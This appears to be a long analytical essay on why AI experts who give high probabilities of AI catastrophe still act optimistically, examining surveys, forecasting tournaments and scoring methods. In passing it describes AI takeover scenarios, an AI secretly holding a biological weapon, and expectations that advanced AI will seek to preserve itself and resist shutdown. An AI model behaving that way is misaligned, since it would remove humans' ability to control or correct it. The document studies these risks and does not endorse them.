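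Roher started work on *The AI Doc* in 2023, at about the time he and his wife learned that they were expecting their first child, and he asked the experts he interviewed whether they would have a child now. The blogger thezvi describes their answers in *Movie Review*. Yudkowsky would not do it in this timeline. Amodei advised people to do what they would have done anyway. Some others wanted to deal with AI first, while nearly all the optimists called this the best time in history to have a child. Roher also told Tristan Harris, whose talk on AI had inspired the film, that he had a baby on the way, and asked whether they were doomed. Harris looked affected, according to Ostrovsky, and replied, "It's not good news."

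Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong, and he gives the same advice as Shapira, who says 50%. Even a very high estimate doesn't determine someone's view on having children. thezvi takes the danger of extinction seriously and still sides with the optimists, arguing that a child is better off with whatever time it gets than with none. Yudkowsky's refusal shows that some people do base their decision on the danger. People disagree partly about whether a life that might end early is worth starting, and estimating the probability of doom can't resolve that.

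### Building it anyway

Staying in the field needs more explaining than having a family, because a researcher's work might bring the disaster closer. In his September 2026 blog post *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes the reasoning he has met among people who believe in the danger and still build AI.

These experts assume that somebody will build superintelligence, and that the first AI able to improve itself will do so faster and faster, because each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The first lab to get there would soon be so far ahead that it could stop every other lab. If its AI shared human values, the world would be safe from less careful builders, and if it did not, nobody would get a second try. A researcher who trusts their own lab to do better than its rivals should therefore hurry. Many of these experts also think that humanity needs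 superintelligence, despite its danger, to survive in the long run.

Much of this depends on the sudden acceleration. If AI improves more gradually, several labs can remain close together, and coming first is worth less. Goedecke notes that Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, joined OpenAI's board anyway. Christiano said he joined because there was a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began his lectures in Toronto two months later, in November, by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems controlling what happens on Earth, with everyone, including Donald Trump, as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people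 would die.

Hinton, who has no lab to defend, says AI is both unstoppable and worth having. In a podcast interview on October 6, 2026, which 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, he said that AI will not stop because the economic interests behind it are too strong and it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. He also said that the risk is not a reason to refuse it. He has found it useful himself. When he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, it designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, where he would once have needed a week.

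To reduce the danger, he would make companies prove that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must. He thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. The hope he expresses is mainly about governments. A closed briefing with US senators had left him slightly more optimistic, though he pointed out that senators who attend such a meeting already care more than most. On *Newsnight* he had said that countries share an interest in not letting AI replace humanity and will end up cooperating, but perhaps not in time.

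Someone can believe that others will build AI regardless without believing that its benefits justify the risk. That person might wish AI had never been possible and still join a lab, but their case for joining fails if governments can in fact stop AI from being built. A person who thinks the benefits justify the risk would want to go ahead even if everyone could agree to stop, and has to show that the benefits are large enough.

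Some defend the second position by pointing to other ways humanity could destroy itself or be destroyed. One interviewee in *The AI Doc* says the question is whether people can survive without advanced AI, and brings up an asteroid strike. Clarke made a similar case to Shapira using nuclear weapons. Shapira agrees that nuclear war is underrated and puts the chance that it throws humanity back to the Stone Age at 1% a year. That adds up to about 21% from 2026 to 2050, well below his 50% for AI, and the survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild. On his figures, building superintelligence to escape nuclear war would mean accepting a larger risk to avoid a smaller one. Someone with Amodei's estimate for AI and Shapira's for nuclear war might find the choice less clear.

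The anonymous researcher thinks that even without AI, human descendants would slowly become bizarre and alien, and that AI mainly speeds this up. The only stable end states they see are runaway competition that leaves no recognizable humans and a permanent totalitarian order with fixed values. They think humanity has to find a way between them over the next hundred years or so. On this view, an 85% chance of disempowerment is terrible, but the future would not have been safe without AI either.

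Off the record, people also give less flattering reasons. Sun told Qureshi that some researchers are hopeful for humanity and some think the technology is inevitable, but that some also want to secure their own position before automation creates a "permanent underclass" of people with nothing left to sell. None of the speakers named here gives that last reason.

A smaller group doesn't mind the prospect of humans losing control. One person at a workshop told Sun that he was more worried about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. Sun doesn't think this view is common at the labs. Someone who holds it can have a high p(doom) and be optimistic without conflict, at least if "doom" includes disempowerment, because they would welcome part of what others call doom.

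Sun heard much less confidence when she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics or their views on AI, said that they had no idea and that it was a scary time. They had jobs in mind rather than extinction, but they work every day on the technology they expect to put that teenager out of work, and they did not hide their unease.

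### Whether the danger feels real

Goedecke admits more openly than most that he doesn't feel the danger. He thinks the recent behavior of AI agents has confirmed many of the early warnings, but the idea of AI killing everyone seems to him "too silly to credit". When a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing argument, he sides with the intuition on principle. He gives no probability. Clarke has the same trouble to a lesser degree. He accepts much of the argument about AI, but nuclear weapons frighten him more from day to day because there are films and constant news stories about them. Videos that act out AI disasters have changed this somewhat, and he has lost sleep over one scenario in which an AI secretly has a biological weapon it could use against everyone.

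Other experts feel the distress without any help. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told an interviewer that he had been unable to sleep for months, as The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* reports. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, has said that he feels guilty for helping to invent it, according to Fortune. By September 2026 he was warning that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Both men show the mood that Yudkowsky and Soares complained was missing in company leaders, and both could speak without considering an AI company's share price.

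The experts quoted here don't quite say that working on the problem keeps them cheerful, though that would be a natural explanation. Roher, who is a filmmaker, comes closest, telling Ostrovsky that he is doing what he can to "ever so slightly bend the arc of this thing". His producer, Ted Tremper, now runs a coalition that organizes creative workers to stand up to big technology companies.

Feynman no longer works on AI but still delights in it. He told Shapira he would love to see data centers spread across the solar system and wants to be alive when it happens. When asked why it would matter if machines replaced people, he said he loves his wife and doesn't want her or their children to die. He invests for retirement and looks forward to getting another dog. He wears a tag with instructions for freezing his brain if he dies, so that someone might revive him later. When he signed up for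 this about ten years earlier, he expected to wake in the 22nd century, but now he thinks he may need it for only a few years.

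## Whether a stated percentage reports a belief

Feynman can say how he arrived at 43%, and Shapira can break his 50% down by date, but most survey respondents just type a number into a box. According to premise (1), that number reports something they believe. The premise could be false even if everyone answers sincerely, because people who have no particular probability in mind may make one up when a researcher asks, and they might make up a very different one if asked differently.

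### The same people, asked twice

The strongest evidence of this comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity from June to October 2022, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. They also debated the threats for four months, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this did little to change either side's views. For the survey, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, most of them from the US and the UK.

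The graduates first answered in percentages. Researchers then gave the same people ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents answered by filling in X in "1 in X".

| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Second answer is smaller by a factor of |
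|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By the second method, the median respondent thought AI was less likely to wipe out humanity this century than a random baby is to become president. It would not be odd for someone who believed that to be cheerful. If experts' stated percentages reflect their beliefs as loosely as these respondents' did, experts may not hold the high estimates that seem to conflict with their optimism.

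The researchers changed both the format and the examples, and either change could have lowered the answers. A commenter on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format, because people see odds such as "1 in a million" when they read about lotteries and percentages when they read about elections, so each format brings a different range of answers to mind. Another commenter suspected the examples, since people who see lightning deaths on the list may infer that the answer should be tiny. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some people the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and give others the "1 in X" format with common examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new material as a hint to revise.

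Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger said these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they had a belief about the risk but no particular number in mind, so they chose one from the examples they were shown.

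If the danger were the same every year, a 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, while a 5% chance would mean about 1,500 years. The experiment does not show which of these, if either, is closer to what the graduates believed, so it would be a mistake to treat the tiny figures as their real opinion.

Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The real figure is around one in 50,000. She could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning, but no similar comparison exists to help anyone estimate the chance of extinction by AI.

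### Whether experts would do the same

The participants in this experiment were members of the public. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a larger experiment on how to ask about rare events. After a few hundred people had answered, some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger did not know whether this would hold up.

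Katja Grace defended the expert survey against the objection in the AI Impacts *FAQ* of October 2025. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. She suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers do stand for something far smaller, but that would not affect the median, which depends only on how many answers lie above and below it. And if 5% is a clumsy way of writing a minuscule number, then 10% and 50% presumably are too, which she finds hard to believe.

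Her other replies concern the effect itself. To her knowledge, researchers had observed it only once, and even if it is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable. If thinking about rare events made people cut their estimates permanently, those who had thought most about AI's dangers should give the lowest numbers, but their numbers are similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

Critics reply by imagining a respondent who thinks "extremely unlikely but not impossible" and, with no figure in mind, looks for one that sounds right. On this account, nobody is rounding 0.0001% up to 5%. Almost every percentage people come across lies between 1 and 99, so 5% sounds very low, while "1 in 20" sounds alarmingly high compared with the odds of a lightning strike. People may then stick to the percentage they gave, which would explain why further thought does not lower it. This explains an answer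 of 5% better than the account Grace rebuts, but it does not explain answers of 50%, which do not sound low on any scale.

The critics' account casts more doubt on the survey's median of 5% than on its finding that many researchers gave 10% or more. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment in the most general terms, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If everyone who answered less than 10% really meant one in a million, the median would fall from 5% to one in a million, but 47% would still have given at least 10%.

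Even a double-digit estimate can be meant as a low one. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said it was not zero, "maybe like 15%". Karger took this as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. Khan may have meant 15% literally and thought it low compared with what she was hearing from others. If she only meant "not very likely", she was not combining optimism with a high estimate.

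Experienced forecasters use very small percentages. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction by AI a median of 0.38%, and the median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow. But most AI authors are not experienced forecasters. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they think that quantitative training and knowledge of AI may make them less susceptible. Familiarity with the question probably helps too, since someone who already has an estimate has less need to invent one. This would help the tournament's experts more than the many survey respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. Even if the effect is far weaker in experts, it could still matter, because a thousandfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

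The objection is much weaker against the people whose numbers started the public argument. Hinton has called an estimate of 1% silly, and Shapira says 50% partly to reject figures like 0.01%. Both have considered and rejected a much lower number, so they at least mean that the risk isn't tiny. Premise (1) is safer for people like them than for a researcher who first saw the question in a survey.

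### When the narrower question gets the higher answer

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
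| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity. People might also use AI to design a virus or fight a catastrophic war. Someone who puts extinction through loss of control at 10% must therefore put extinction through AI advances of any kind at 10% or more. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice the median answer to the broader one.

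Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper that Grace and colleagues cite. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviets would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario required the same break in relations plus an invasion. A specific story is easier to imagine than a bare outcome, and people tend to judge events they can easily imagine as more likely. "Humans fail to control AI" gives respondents a specific story, while "AI advances" leaves them to supply one.

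Each respondent in the AI survey saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency was between groups, and no individual broke the rule. Grace and colleagues had formed the groups at random, so they should have held much the same views. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. Answers cluster on round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers differ. The share giving at least 10% rose by only four points, from 47% to 51%, which could be chance with groups of this size. However, the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Some respondents may also have misread the narrower question as asking how likely extinction is if control fails, in which case a higher answer would be consistent.

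Fewer people gave at least 10% when the question added a limit of 100 years. That is consistent, because something can't be more likely to happen within a century than to happen at all.

Answers to other questions in the survey contradicted each other more. Respondents collectively saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave answers equivalent to 34 years. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered such questions said at least once that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which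 is impossible.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a November 2025 post, accuses the institute of misreporting experts' forecasts as the probabilities of different AI scenarios. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a given scenario. The institute has since reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Someone could expect 23% of colleagues to choose it and still think it has only a 5% chance of being the best description. The post also uses the 750,000-fold gap among college graduates to argue that wording matters in surveys of this kind.

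These contradictions are all smaller than the one in the "1 in X" result. They suggest that many researchers have a rough sense of the danger, which they could report as 5% in one survey and 10% in another. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but someone who believes the risk is "somewhere around 5% or 10%" can still be accused of inconsistency.

### Fifty-fifty, and two outcomes in one answer

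Some people who say "fifty-fifty" mean that they have no idea, as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out in 1999. In many surveys, far more people answer 50% than 40% or 60%, partly because some respondents use it to avoid giving a probability at all. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that this "fifty-fifty blip" was weaker when they presented probabilities as numbers, with or without words, than when they used words alone. Researchers can also explain the scale beforehand. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, respondents first read that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not.

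Answers of this kind may have inflated one of the survey's averages. The mean answer to the broadest extinction question was 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in the five-way question was only 9%. The second figure should be higher, since extremely bad outcomes include extinction, permanent disempowerment and others (leaving aside disasters caused by AI below the level of HLMI, which the five-way question did not cover). But when people divide 100% among five outcomes, every point they give to catastrophe must come from something better, so 50% is no longer the easy answer. If one respondent in ten had answered 50% to the extinction question to mean "I don't know", that alone would have added five points to the mean. The median, which was 5% for both questions, would have changed much less.

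Answers in the middle of the scale were far more common at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, for a question adapted from the expert survey. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the two surveys. The organizers had also added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and had people choose a band instead of typing a number. Someone with no opinion could easily choose a middle band, but nobody can tell how many of the audience did so for that reason.

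Feynman's first number was 50% too, but he has revised it for years, so by now it does say something about what he thinks.

A percentage can also report a real belief about something other than what readers assume. Headlines about the 2023 survey said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the question also covered disempowerment. Grace explains in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that she and her colleagues wanted to include any future that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, though she sees some evidence that it is a small part. A respondent might also associate extinction with a plague and disempowerment with a slow transfer of decisions to machines, and find only one of them plausible.

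The tournament's question about AI covered only extinction, and the AI experts' final median estimate was 3%. This suggests literal extinction is a substantial part of what some experts have in mind, although these were different people, and the organizers had given them a list of earlier estimates that may have influenced theirs.

### Who answers

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher expects. Someone who sees a 30% chance of HLMI, and a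 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is built, would enter 10% in the five-way question but believe the overall risk from HLMI is 3%. However, the separate extinction questions did not include that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She is partly right about seniority, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. But highly cited respondents gave similar estimates to everyone else. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Their lower response rate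 would have made the field look less worried than it is.

Grace's main defense is that the extinction questions could not easily have kept people away, since the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of those who started, 95% finished. She calculates that the true median would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction question. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but they can make up at most about a tenth of respondents.

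She has less information about people who never opened the survey. In 2024 she added a link for them to explain why, and only 12 people used it. Two of them said one reason was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Even if none of the researchers who didn't respond would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, nearly 1,600 respondents did, or about 8.5% of those Grace and colleagues reached. Bias in who responds can change how common these views appear, but it doesn't affect whether a particular respondent who wrote 10% believes it, and the charge of inconsistency is about individuals.

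Two of the complaints in Scientific American do concern individuals. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objects that the questions don't say how AI would cause extinction. People hold many beliefs without a careful analysis or a mechanism in mind, but such beliefs are the most likely to change with the wording of the question.

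### What researchers worry about most

A survey led by University College London and published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 seems to point the other way. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting 3,718 of the answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios and calls the results a corrective to media hype.

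Grace notes that only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded, compared with 15% for hers, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. But the two results would be compatible even if both surveys were perfect, because asking what worries people most is different from asking how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may also think it will almost certainly flood the next election with lies, and may worry more about the election because it is close and she can picture it.

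In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest share for any of the eleven AI scenarios in the question. The scenario in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern. Yet most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

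Unlike a percentage, the open question does test whether the danger comes to mind when nobody has mentioned it. It did for about 126 of Karanam's respondents, who are very unlikely to have got the idea from the question's wording. The answers don't show whether the rest think extinction by AI is impossible, have never considered it, or would have named it second.

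## Whether the numbers can be accurate

A person can sincerely put the chance of extinction at 10% without having good grounds for the figure. That alone doesn't resolve the apparent inconsistency, since a mistaken belief can conflict with someone's conduct as much as a correct one. But if experts have good reason to distrust their own estimates, they may have an excuse for not acting on them.

### How to score a forecast

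Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. To check this, someone has to collect many of their forecasts, group those with the same probability and count how many of the events in each group happened. The Brier score, a common overall measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

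Suppose it rains on one day out of ten, and three forecasters each give the same chance of rain every day:

| Forecast for each day | Score on a dry day | Score on the wet day | Average over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Over the ten days, the calibrated forecaster narrowly wins. On any single dry day, the person who said that rain was impossible does best.

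A forecast of extinction by 2100 can be checked against only one outcome. If humanity survives, even by luck, someone who said 0% will get a Brier score of 0 and someone who said 10% will get 0.01, where lower is better. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. So the lowest forecast will get the best score whenever anyone is around to check.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their estimate of AI catastrophe is accurate, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to show reliably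 which forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

A person's forecasts of 1% can be checked separately from their other forecasts. Suppose someone gave 1% to 300 unrelated events that each had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Almost certainly none of them happened, whereas if 1% had been right, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one. But this test would only show that the person misjudges rare events of a kind that can be checked within a few years. Someone could judge those well and still be badly wrong about extinction.

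### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an unusually thorough attempt to get considered estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute took the participants through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction were:

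| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100.

The differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the medians. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned a factor of about ten billion. Some of this spread means little, because a person who says one in a billion and a person who says one in a trillion both think it won't happen. The gap between 0.25% and 12% matters much more, because someone might well make different decisions depending on which estimate they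 believed.

The expert median also comes from a small and unusual group of 29 AI experts. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Worry about extinction is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

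In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say that the two sides' failure to persuade each other would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they were less likely to be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Some participants blamed the format instead. The debates were in writing, mostly under anonymous usernames, and one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

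The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds, but even the best question was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. They also spent dozens of hours on each other's arguments, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to haste or bad formatting.

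Both groups saw roughly a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction or a comparable collapse within the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when the danger comes. Someone who hears only the skeptics' 0.12% would think they are far more confident in humanity's future than they are.

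### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the probabilities they gave to what actually happened show:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
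| The score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad, a forecast of 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84 and one of 2.3% earns 0.95, close to the worst possible.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts made bigger mistakes on other questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation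 of current trends. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their views on extinction and found correlations close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can be dismissed as poor forecasters. But the comparison used only 38 questions, just a few of them about AI, and could easily have missed a modest link.

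AI's surprising speed is still a reason to doubt the lowest estimates, to the extent that they relied on slow progress. If AI surpasses people in the 2030s rather than the 2090s, there will be far more time before 2100 for something to go wrong. But speed alone doesn't determine whether people will be able to control AI. More forecasting questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

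### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree about the risk because they picture AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those invited, whether they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other group saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

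Safety researchers and academics disagreed especially sharply about the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93.

Many respondents did not know the arguments for the danger well. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism.

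The link is weak, however. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Field gave participants short readings, several of which warned about dangerous technology, but their opinions barely changed. Only about 9% of the sample, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

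The clusters overlapped. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think the risk is smaller than others claim but still worth attention.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction against the outcome, so Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring it against other forecasts. Organizers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to be careful and honest should try to work out the truth, because the other team will be trying to do the same.

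The method can go wrong if people expect others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If all three write zero without thinking, their answers match and they collect the full prize, just as they would if they had all done serious modeling and arrived at 500 million. To prevent this, everyone has to know that at least one participant will do the work properly, because the others can then match that person's answer only by doing the work too.

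In June 2021, researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered questions about Covid cases, the weather and oil prices less than a month ahead. The researchers offered one group prizes for coming closest to what happened and another group prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those who tried to predict the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people were, those who tried to predict the outcomes did slightly better than those who tried to match the superforecasters.

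A little research on oil prices brings people closer to the truth and to one another, because anyone can look up today's price. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research does this for extinction by AI, where there is so little evidence to find. They add that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an easy answer to copy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who advocate the method, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that its gains may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

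In the tournament, the forecasters who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every cause, while those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The worried forecasters may be poorer judges, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. That gives an advantage to anyone whose own view is close to the typical one, which in this tournament was that extinction is unlikely. Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict others' answers, also can't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them share.

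### Whether to use such numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable model. Astronomers do some of both for asteroids, using the thousands of small impacts they have seen to work out how often large ones should occur. Neither approach is available for extinction by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but that figure would describe today's systems and not the ones people fear.

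*Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list everything advanced AI might lead to, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning without such a list. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up the risk one scenario at a time, but less so for someone who asks only whether any humans will be alive in 2100, because that question has only two possible answers.

That leaves only personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for restricting what people may do. They also suspect that these judgments are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to join the field, and because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. But they object only to using these numbers in public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A researcher can therefore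 agree with them and still consult a personal estimate when deciding whether to leave a lab.

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. If they call a risk "negligible", readers will attach different numbers to the word. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

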